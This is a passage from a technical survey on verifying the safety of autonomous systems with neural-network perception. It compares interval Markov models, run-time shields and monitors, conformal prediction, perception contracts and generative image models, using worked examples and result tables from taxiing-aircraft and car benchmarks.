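| Lighting | Maximum failure probability |
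|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The model with a single table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it by almost half in the dark. Most of the 3.0% maximum in bright light comes from the assumption about how the aircraft starts. An aircraft that starts centered and straight fails with probability 0.9%, and one that starts at the far right, heading right, fails with probability 22.1%. The maximum weights these starts by 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 22.1% = 3.0%.

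Keeping the lighting fixed within a scenario also lets the model represent some persistent errors. A dark taxiway stays dark for 20 steps, so the darkness can keep causing mistakes. The single-table model in this comparison effectively redraws the lighting at every step, so a mistake caused by darkness does not make the next one more likely.

### When the order of conditions is unknown

A designer may not know when it will get dark. For this case, the paper gives a rule that covers any order of scenarios. The designer looks for a condition on the probabilities of the starting states with two properties. Whenever it holds at the start of a scenario, the scenario fails with probability at most ε, and if the system survives, the condition holds again at the end. The probability of failure over k scenarios is then at most

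1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In the two-state example, a suitable condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution then has probability 0.7 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, so ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is too low. For two scenarios, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.83² = 0.311, close to the exact worst case of 0.301.

The rule is less useful for the real network. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the researchers found a condition with ε = 0.306, which allows a failure probability of up to 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five. For bright scenarios alone, they found a condition with ε = 0.01, which keeps the failure probability below 10% after ten scenarios.

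They also applied the method to a simulated race car that senses the track with lidar. The conditions are straight segments, left turns and right turns, and a failure means hitting the edge of the track or taking too long. If the car has at least a 90% chance of starting each course well placed, it fails with probability at most 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. A designer could therefore use the car on a clockwise track and improve its left turns before using it on others. But a bound for every possible track requires ε = 0.74, which is too high to be useful.

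On straight track, the computed failure probability is exactly 0 for any number of segments. This result depends on point estimates. The researchers evaluated the network on 1,000 simulated lidar readings per state, so an error that never appeared in a state's readings could still have a true rate of about 0.3%.

Intervals would fix this weakness. An engineer could build an IMDP for each condition and use the lowest of the minimum safety probabilities as a lower bound for any run in which the condition stays the same. Each condition would need its own images, and the error level would have to cover the intervals for all conditions together. If the light can change during a run, letting the scheduler choose the condition at each step would give a valid but looser bound.

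A separate model for each condition also requires a complete list of conditions. The paper's list is finite, and the researchers leave gradual changes, such as fading light at dusk, for future work. Models for "bright" and "dark" don't establish anything about dusk unless its error rates lie within the range the models cover.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, avoid needing a list by treating the environment as random. They learn an IMDP for each of several sampled environments, then bound the risk that a control policy performs worse than a stated level in an unsampled environment. In a simplified version, if a car meets its safety requirement in 100 randomly chosen environments, then with 95% confidence it would fail in at most 3% of all environments, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Their guarantee also accounts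 for the uncertainty in each IMDP. The guarantee holds only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so 100 environments sampled in summer would provide no guarantee for snow.

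## Can an interval model block unsafe actions while the system runs?

While the system runs, a shield checks each action the controller proposes against a model of the system, then allows or blocks it. Scarbro and Mangal built a shield from the same kind of probability intervals that the earlier sections used for verification, in which a model checker bounds the probability of failure before the system runs.

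The main difficulty is that the true state is hidden during operation. The controller has only the reports, so the shield has to infer the state from them. The intervals bound the probability of each report in each state, and a model checker can use them directly because it goes through the states one by one.

### Judging an action without knowing the state

Scarbro and Mangal start from a shield for a system with perfect perception. For each true state, this shield lists the actions that keep the system within a set of safe states with probability at least γ. On a taxiway, for example, it might let an aircraft near the left edge go straight or turn right, but not turn left.

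With imperfect perception, the aircraft could be in any of several states. A belief is a probability distribution over these states, given the reports and actions so far. The shield scores an action by adding up the probabilities of the states in which the action is permitted, and admits it if the score is at least a threshold β. If the aircraft is centered with probability 0.9 and near the left edge with probability 0.1, turning left scores 0.9, so a shield with β = 0.95 blocks it.

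An MDP whose controller receives only reports about the state is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. If the error rates are exact, there is one belief at each step. Scarbro and Mangal use an interval POMDP, in which the dynamics are exact but the probability of each report lies in a Clopper-Pearson interval. Different rates within the intervals lead to different beliefs, so the shield must keep a set of beliefs and allow an action only if its score is at least β under every one.

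### From intervals to a set of beliefs

The worked example has two states, called here "centered" and "near the left edge", and the system never moves between them. The probability that the aircraft is centered is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports "centered". It does this with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the aircraft is centered and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is near the left edge.

If b is the old probability of "centered", and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of this report in the two states, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

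b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂)

This value rises with b and w₁ and falls with w₂, so its limits come from the ends of the ranges:

| | b | w₁ | w₂ | New probability of "centered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28/0.52 = 7/13 ≈ 0.54 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54/0.62 = 27/31 ≈ 0.87 |

Turning left is safe only if the aircraft is centered, so the turn's worst-case score is 0.54. A shield with β = 0.6 blocks the turn. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate a single probability of 0.73 and allow the turn.

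With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because each update can multiply the number of its corners. Scarbro and Mangal keep only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. The resulting envelope contains every belief the intervals allow and usually some they rule out.

They compute each limit with a linear program, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Bayes' rule does not fit this form, because it multiplies two unknowns and then divides by a total that is also unknown. They replace each product with four linear inequalities that allow every value the product can take. For a belief of 0.5 and a rate of 0.8 in the ranges above, the product is 0.40, but the inequalities allow 0.39 to 0.41. They remove the division by rescaling the variables so that the total is fixed,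 which doesn't change the answer.

To measure how loose the envelope is, they compared it with beliefs calculated from randomly chosen rates. On the taxiing problem, an action's worst-case score was on average about 5 percentage points lower in the envelope than among the sampled beliefs. The true looseness may be smaller, since sampling can miss the most extreme beliefs. When the sampled rates stayed fixed for the whole run, the gap was about 6 points, so guarding against rates that change at every step adds little looseness here.

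The update treats every report as new evidence, which is a problem if errors persist. In the two-state example, a second report of "centered" raises the lowest probability from 0.54 to 0.67, and after six such reports it is 0.95. But if the same sun glare causes all six reports, the last five add no information and the true probability could still be 0.54. A shield with β = 0.95 would then admit a left turn even though the probability that it is safe could be only 0.54. Like the bounds computed at design time, the shield is valid only if each rate stays inside its interval regardless of the network's earlier reports.

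### How much safety does the shield guarantee?

Scarbro and Mangal prove that, with the chosen confidence over the data, a system that starts in a safe state and takes only admitted actions stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(β·γ)ᴴ

At each step, the action is one that the perfect-perception shield permits with probability at least β, and such an action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ. The bound multiplies these probabilities over all the steps, so it shrinks quickly. In their benchmarks γ is 1, which leaves βᴴ. For 20 steps of the taxiing problem, the guarantee and the measured results were:

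| Threshold β | Guaranteed probability of no failure | Measured share of runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The guarantee is far below the measured values because the proof assumes that any action the perfect-perception shield would forbid causes immediate failure, although the aircraft often survives such actions. β would have to be at least 0.9974 to guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps. The theorem also assumes that the shield always allows at least one action.

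*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this decay by limiting the probability of failure over the whole run. Suppose the limit is 5%, and an action leads to a risky state with probability at most 0.1 and otherwise to a safer one. The shield can then set a limit of 41% for the risky state and 1% for the safer one, because 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5%. Each state's limit must be at least the lowest failure probability that any controller can guarantee from that state. The failure probability of the whole run then stays within 5%, however long the run lasts.

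In tests of the method, shields built from point estimates often broke the safety requirement when there were few samples. Shields built from intervals met it, but for some problems, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could be built. The method also requires the controller to see the true state, so it does not apply directly to a system whose network misreports the state.

### Failures and stuck runs

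Scarbro and Mangal tested shields on four problems: TaxiNet; Obstacle, a grid with obstacles; CartPole, a cart that balances a pole; and Refuel, a grid the same size as Obstacle's on which a vehicle can also run out of fuel. In each test, a controller trained by trial and error proposed the actions. If the shield blocked a proposal, the program picked at random from the actions the shield allowed. If the shield blocked every action, the run ended as "stuck".

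The envelope was compared with four simpler shields. One keeps a single belief calculated from point estimates, another keeps up to 500 sampled beliefs, and a third uses only the latest report. The fourth, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), tracks which states are possible but not how likely each one is.

For each shield, the table gives the results at the threshold with the fewest failures, based on 200 runs with error rates drawn at random from the intervals:

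| Problem | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| TaxiNet | Latest report | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | Possible states | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
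| Obstacle | Sampled beliefs | 8.5% | 86% | 5.5% |
| Obstacle | Latest report | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacle | Possible states | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The envelope's failure rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the single belief's on both problems, but it left four in five Obstacle runs stuck. Obstacle has 50 states but only three possible reports, so many states remain plausible, and they often require different actions. Its intervals also come from hand-written error rates with added noise, whereas TaxiNet's come from real image counts.

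A conservative shield can leave a system stuck, with no action it is allowed to take. The system then needs a fallback, such as taking another image, stopping or alerting a human operator. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait, but a car that stops in a highway lane creates a new danger. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) suggest computing before deployment how often a system would get stuck, so that its designers can adjust the shield.

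Whether the envelope is worth using depends on how bad a stuck run is compared with a failure. Suppose a failure has a penalty of 1 and a stuck run has a penalty of c. On TaxiNet at β = 0.90, the single-belief shield had 36% failures and 1% stuck runs, so its average penalty is 0.36 + 0.01c. The envelope's average penalty is 0.255 + 0.215c. The envelope is better if c is below about 0.5, which seems likely for an aircraft that can stop.

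Other results weaken the case for the envelope. In a separate set of TaxiNet runs, with error rates chosen to cause as many failures as possible, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope and 29.5% for the single belief. The envelope left 19.5% of those runs stuck, compared with 0.5% for the single belief, so the envelope comes out ahead only if c is below about 0.13. On Obstacle, unfavorable error rates narrowed the gap in failures to 7.5% for the envelope against 12% for the single belief, a difference that could be chance with 200 runs.

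None of these shields makes TaxiNet safe enough to use. Even with the envelope, about a quarter of runs failed within 20 steps. Scarbro and Mangal attribute these failures to the perception component. Its outputs often leave several positions plausible, and a shield that blocks overconfident actions still cannot determine which position is correct.

The envelope was too slow for the two larger problems, CartPole (82 states) and Refuel (344 states). On TaxiNet, which has 16 states, an update took 83 milliseconds, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds for a single belief. The envelope's slowness hardly mattered on CartPole, where every shield that could run had failures in at most 3% of runs and left none stuck. On Refuel, the single-belief shield prevented all failures but left 84% of runs stuck, while the latest-report shield at a lower threshold completed 97% safely and failed in 3%. Sampled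 beliefs were fast enough for all four problems, but they carry no guarantee because the sample can miss the worst belief.

### Why do simpler shields block so much?

Carr and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, that the system never enters a forbidden state. To compute their shield, an engineer needs to know only which transitions and reports are possible, not how likely they are. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also uses lists of possible states, which a program can update without probabilities.

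This works well if each report rules out most states. But a state with a probability of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.49, so a rare perception error can block an otherwise safe action. On TaxiNet, no starting list let the aircraft avoid failure with certainty. Scarbro and Mangal computed this shield from point estimates, and one that also accounted for errors absent from the data would be even stricter.

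Scarbro and colleagues' shield uses conformal prediction, which makes the network output a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Raising the probability makes the sets larger, so the shield allows fewer actions.

Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with their own on data from a simulated taxiing robot:

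| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Envelope | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield avoided failures mainly by stopping most runs, and at a lower confidence level it failed in three out of four runs. But it uses only the current image, while the envelope and the single belief also use earlier reports, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of conformal prediction from the effect of having no memory. The printed confidence intervals for the envelope and the single belief match 100 runs, not the stated 200.

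The two approaches also give different guarantees. The conformal probability is an average over the states in the calibration data, so it may not hold once a shield changes how often the system visits each state. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave a guarantee for the closed loop to future work. The interval for a given state does not depend on how often the system visits that state, but the experiment did not test this advantage because it assumed that visit frequencies stayed the same.

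### Monitors that raise an alarm

A run-time monitor estimates the risk of failure and raises an alarm when the risk is too high, but leaves the choice of action to another part of the system. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an aircraft that must decide whether to abort a landing because a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. They model the vehicle's movements with an MDP because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to all of them. Each possible scheduler gives a different belief, and the number of beliefs to track can grow exponentially. To avoid tracking them all, they use a model checker to compute the highest risk consistent with the reports so far. This takes polynomial time but must be done during operation.

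In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) use model checking in advance to find the minimum safety probability for every state and control action, and store the results in a table. During operation, the monitor averages these values, weighted by the current belief about the state. Suppose the table gives 0.99 for a centered aircraft and 0.60 for one near the edge. With the single belief of 0.73 that the aircraft is centered, from the earlier example, the monitor computes 0.73 × 0.99 + 0.27 × 0.60 = 0.88.

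They prove that this estimate is conservative if the model is conservative and the beliefs are calibrated, meaning that a state given probability 0.3 is the true one 30% of the time. They tested the monitor on two simulated water tanks with noisy sensors. Filling the table for 51,005 starting conditions took about 24 hours. The tanks ran empty or overflowed in 74 of 500 trials, and the predicted safety probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.25 percentage points.

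However, Cleaveland and colleagues could not prove that their perception model was conservative, because it used average error frequencies. The interval models in the earlier sections address this gap. An engineer could also replace the single belief with an envelope of beliefs. In the same example, the lowest belief in the envelope, 7/13, gives a safety estimate of 0.81 instead of 0.88.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) puts intervals into the monitor's model. The intervals are learned from simulated runs, and the monitor outputs the highest risk that any probabilities within them allow. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, this risk is never lower than the estimate of an ideal monitor with the exact model. The learning program also looks for sequences of reports whose lowest and highest possible risks are far apart,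 and collects more data on those sequences.

In a test with one robot tracking another, a monitor built from point estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the report sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Point estimates took 1.8 milliseconds and interval estimates took 20 milliseconds on a slightly larger version of the problem, both fast enough for many uses. The computation for the largest model, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours.

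Unlike Clopper-Pearson intervals, the learned intervals do not come with a confidence level. Skurka and colleagues prove only that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, provided the model has the right states. When they hid some of the relevant variables from the learning program in a snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor also underestimated the risk for a significant number of sequences.

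## How do interval models compare with direct testing and other bounds on perception?

The simplest alternative to an interval model is to run the whole system many times and count the crashes. Direct testing requires no bins, no surrogate curve and no assumption that detection depends only on the current state. An interval model is therefore worth building only if it can provide information that direct testing can't.

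### Counting crashes

Suppose n independent runs end without a crash. As with a test that finds no errors, the upper limit on the crash probability p at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. It takes 300 runs without a crash to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000. One crash raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

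A car has to be much safer than the requirement to pass such a test reliably. If the true rate is one crash in 2,000 approaches, 3,000 runs have only a 22% chance of ending without a crash. For a 90% chance, the true rate has to be about one in 28,000.

Persistent errors do not invalidate a direct test, because each run counts as one trial. If sun glare hides the obstacle in every image of a run, the run ends in a crash, which the test counts. But the runs must be independent and must sample conditions in the same proportions as real use.

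Cleaveland and colleagues checked their interval model against a direct test of 500 braking drives. The model used images from another 500 drives, but its range contained the direct test's whole interval at every bin width. For this one controller and starting point, the direct test was at least as precise and needed fewer assumptions.

### What an interval model can add

The advantage of an interval model is that engineers can reuse its detection intervals for a new controller, starting state or safety property, as long as the change doesn't affect the images taken in each state.

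Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that each of ten controllers crashes less than once in 1,000 approaches at each of four starting speeds. To be 95% confident in all 40 results together, it needs about 6,700 crash-free runs for each, or 267,000 in total. With an interval model, it runs the model checker 40 times on the same intervals. All 40 answers are valid whenever the intervals are correct, so the 95% confidence in the intervals covers all the answers together.

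An interval model can also bound the probability of failures that are too rare to observe. Suppose a car takes one picture in each of five bins and crashes only if the network misses the obstacle in all five. Suppose also that the network missed 100 of 1,000 test images in each bin, and that the miss rate is constant within each bin. The 99% interval for each miss rate has an upper limit of about 12.7%, so the crash probability is at most 0.127⁵, or about one in 30,000. A direct test would need 90,000 runs without a crash to establish the same bound.

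However, this small number depends on the assumption that a direct test does not need. If the network always misses either all five pictures or none, the same 5,000 images are compatible with a crash rate of 10%.

The experiments so far only partly support the claim about reuse. Cleaveland and colleagues reused their constant-speed data for a braking car, but they tried only one controller, one starting state and one property in CARLA. The experiments also don't test the claim about rare failures, because the car crashed often.

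Interval models have two other practical advantages over direct testing. Engineers can collect images for an interval model on a real road by photographing a parked car from a slow vehicle. Direct testing requires thousands of full-speed approaches, which are feasible only in a simulator, whose images may differ from real ones. A direct test also needs a probability for everything that varies between runs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* points out that statistical simulation is unsuitable for models that leave some choices open, such as the order of bright and dark periods. An interval model can let the scheduler choose the worst order.

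### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to calculate a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. Suppose an engineer measures 99 position errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. If the next error arises in the same way, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th error on the list.

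With N measured errors and an allowed failure probability α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is greater than N, there is no finite limit. At α = 0.05, the engineer needs at least 19 errors to get a finite limit.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from successive images in one run usually aren't exchangeable. An engineer could instead compute a separate limit for each time step from many runs and combine the limits with the union bound. For 90 steps and an overall α of 0.05, this takes at least 1,799 runs, and the limits tend to be loose.

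Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, compute a limit for each region of the state space instead, because perception errors often depend more on the system's state than on the time. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the system many times with its real controller, and record the true states and the perception errors.
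2. For each run, find the largest error in each region.
3. Apply conformal prediction to these largest errors to get a limit for each region. The regions' error levels add up to α.
4. Use reachability analysis to compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could reach while its errors stay within the limits.

Each run contributes one number per region, so the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. By the union bound, a new run stays within all the limits, and therefore within the computed sets, with probability at least 1 − α over the randomness in both the recorded runs and the new run.

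Geng and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. They compared it with an earlier conformal method that sets a limit for each time step and weights the steps to make the limits tighter. These are the results with the smallest sets for each method, at α = 0.05:

| | Mountain car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 90 | 50 |
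| Runs used to choose the regions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Runs used to compute the limits | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Total size of the sets, limits by region | 4.36 | 2.456 m² |
| Total size of the sets, limits by time | 5.51 | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the limits, by region | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Test runs within the limits, by time | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Computing time, by region | 256 hours | 213 hours |
| Computing time, by time | 48 hours | 196 hours |

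The regions reduced the total size of the sets by 21% for the mountain car but by only 0.5% for the racing car. They helped slightly more with the distance that matters for the racing car, keeping its sets 21 cm from the walls instead of 20 cm. With only two regions, the mountain car's sets were at least 70% larger than with limits by time.

The mountain car's network was trained on images without the blur present in its camera images, a difference Geng and colleagues describe as a distribution shift. But the runs used to set the limits had the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the limits can account for a network working outside its training conditions. It does not test whether they remain valid when conditions change after calibration.

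### Whole runs or separate states?

The conformal guarantee covers whole runs, while an interval model starts from error rates in separate states. Covering whole runs avoids the problem of persistent errors, but ruling out rare failures then takes many runs. To guarantee that 99.9% of runs stay within the limits in seven regions, an engineer needs at least 6,999 runs, compared with 3,000 crash-free runs for a direct test.

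The recorded runs can also serve as a direct test. If none of the 1,000 runs behind the racing car's limits hit a wall, the collision probability is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee for the same runs allows up to 5%. Reachability analysis adds a set of possible positions at every step, which an engineer can check against several safety properties at once. A new controller would need new runs, though, because it can change which states the car visits and how long it stays in each region.

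The conformal method is also a poor fit for a detector that reports only "obstacle" or "no obstacle". If the network misses 10% of images independently and a run contains 40 images, about 98.5% of runs include at least one miss, so the limits have to allow misses. Reachability analysis then has to consider the worst case within those limits, in which the network misses the obstacle in every image and the car never brakes. An interval model also bounds the probability of a miss, so it can be used to show that 40 misses in a row are extremely unlikely. Limits on the size of errors work better for numerical estimates, such as a position that is usually slightly wrong.

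### Perception contracts

A perception contract is an error bound strict enough to keep the system safe and loose enough for the network to meet. For example, suppose a network estimates a car's distance to an obstacle. The car travels at 20 m/s and must begin braking more than 30 m away. It takes a picture every 2 m and brakes fully to a stop once the estimate falls to 40 m or less. If the estimate is never more than 8 m too high, the car begins braking no later than its first picture at a true distance of 32 m or less. Because the pictures are 2 m apart, the car takes that picture more than 30 m away, so "at most 8 m too high" is a sufficient contract.

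Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a rule that assigns a set of permitted outputs M(x) to each true state x. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment under consideration, the network's output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its safety requirement whichever outputs in M(x) the controller receives.

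Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the dynamics alone. Whether outputs conform to the contract depends on the black box, so engineers test conformance on samples. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples, n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), where δ is the error level and ε is the allowed gap between the measured and true shares of conforming outputs. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 15,000 samples. If the contract was fixed in advance and every sample conforms, then at least 99% of all outputs conform, with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, an exact calculation gives the same guarantee with only 299 samples.

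This test falls short of a proof of safety for two reasons. First, the published algorithm measures conformance on the same samples it uses to fit the contract, but Hoeffding's inequality requires a contract chosen without those samples. Separate test data would fix this. Second, the safety theorem requires every output to conform. If 1% of outputs don't, up to 40% of runs with 40 images could contain an output that violates the contract.

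Contracts have the advantage that they can identify the conditions in which a system is safe. Li and colleagues' program starts with a range of environments and narrows that range until it either proves the requirement or finds a counterexample, provided that the learned contracts converge to the network's behaviour as the range shrinks. They applied the program to an aircraft landing system with six state variables and a racing drone with twelve. It can flag a low sun, for example, as a potentially unsafe condition.

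*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) bounds the error near the training data using a limit on how fast the error changes. If the error is 0.1 m at a training point and changes by at most 0.2 m per metre, it is at most 0.2 m half a metre away. As with enlargement, the hard part is justifying the limit on the rate of change.

Contracts can also be used in reverse while a system runs, to bound the true value given a network's output. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned to map the output to a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that used these sets landed a quadcopter safely, while one without them failed. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, make the controller act on the riskiest state in such a set. In 45 simulated cruise-control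 scenarios that had been unsafe, this kept the car safe in 33 and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not always contain the true state.

If a network violates its contract, the proof no longer applies, and the contract gives no crash probability. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* gives this as a reason to use probabilistic models instead.

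### Modelling the image

Neural-network verification tools can calculate bounds on a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs. To use them on a car between 30 and 31 m from an obstacle, an engineer has to specify every image the camera could take in that range, which requires a model of the camera and the scene. Without that model, the engineer can check small pixel changes to particular images, but not the effects of a new position or a skid mark.

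For simple scenes, geometry provides the model. An object W metres wide at a distance of Z metres appears f × W/Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a stop sign 0.75 m wide spans 25 pixels at 30 m and 24.2 pixels at 31 m. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends this calculation to every pixel and uses it to train networks that estimate the camera's position and orientation, with a proven limit on the error. The limit requires a calibrated camera and a flat object of known shape that is fully in view. Positions that differ clearly must also produce different images, and the real image must differ from the ideal one by no more than a stated amount of pixel noise.

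*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) propagates bounds on each pixel through the controller and the dynamics to find the states a system could reach. But *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that geometric camera models don't apply to complex scenes.

For those scenes, researchers train a second network to generate the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator trained on 10,000 simulated runway images, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The generator produces an image from an aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers that represent other variation. The researchers connected it to the control network and computed the range of possible steering angles in each of 16,384 cells.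 They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width if the initial heading error is reasonably small.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how well these images match the training images by finding the closest generated image to each one. They also narrowed the range of the random numbers from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values near the ends often produced unrealistic images. The narrower range hardly affected the measured match, but it shows that the proof depends on judgements about which images are realistic.

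Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the random numbers, so that each state produces exactly one image. In a braking test with CARLA images, this made the bounds on the safety margin about three times narrower. Training the generator to make the control network act as it does on real images narrowed them a little further. Even so, after 800 seconds, the program could not determine whether the car met its requirement for 56% of the starting conditions. The starting conditions covered only distances of 6 to 8 m and speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s. Across the four test systems, image generation and the control network caused on average 67% to 78% of the looseness in the bounds. The proofs apply to the system with generated images, and Geng and colleagues leave the transfer to the real camera for future work.

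### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Access needed | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Errors that persist within a run | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | Repeated runs of the whole system | Independent runs in representative conditions | Confidence interval for the crash rate | Included | 500 braking drives in CARLA |
| Interval model | Labelled outputs, plus the controller and dynamics | Sufficient enlargement; detection depends only on the modelled state | Bounds on the safety probability, with a stated confidence | Can invalidate the bounds | YOLO11 braking; mountain car with 1,008 tiles |
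| Conformal limits by region | Labelled runs with the final controller, plus the dynamics | New runs exchangeable with recorded ones | Whole run stays in the computed sets with a chosen probability | Allowed | Camera-based mountain car; lidar racing car |
| Perception contract | Labelled outputs, plus the controller and dynamics | Every output conforms | Safety in the stated conditions | Allowed within the error bound | Flight systems with 6 and 12 state variables |
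| Geometric image model | Camera parameters and object shape | Known flat object; limited pixel noise | Limit on the error of each estimate | Allowed within the noise limit | Single traffic signs and runway markings |
| Generated images | Labelled images and the control network's parameters | Generator covers the real images | Safety for the generated images | Allowed if the generator covers them | Small networks; images up to 96 by 96 pixels |

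Direct testing complements interval models because a short test can expose a badly wrong model. In the five-picture example, the model's maximum crash probability is one in 30,000. If misses persist and the true rate is 10%, 50 full runs have a 99.5% chance of including at least one crash. If the model's bound were correct, that chance would be below 0.2%, so a crash would be strong evidence against the model. Smaller errors take more runs to find. If the true rate were one in 3,000, ten times the bound, it would take about 9,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash.
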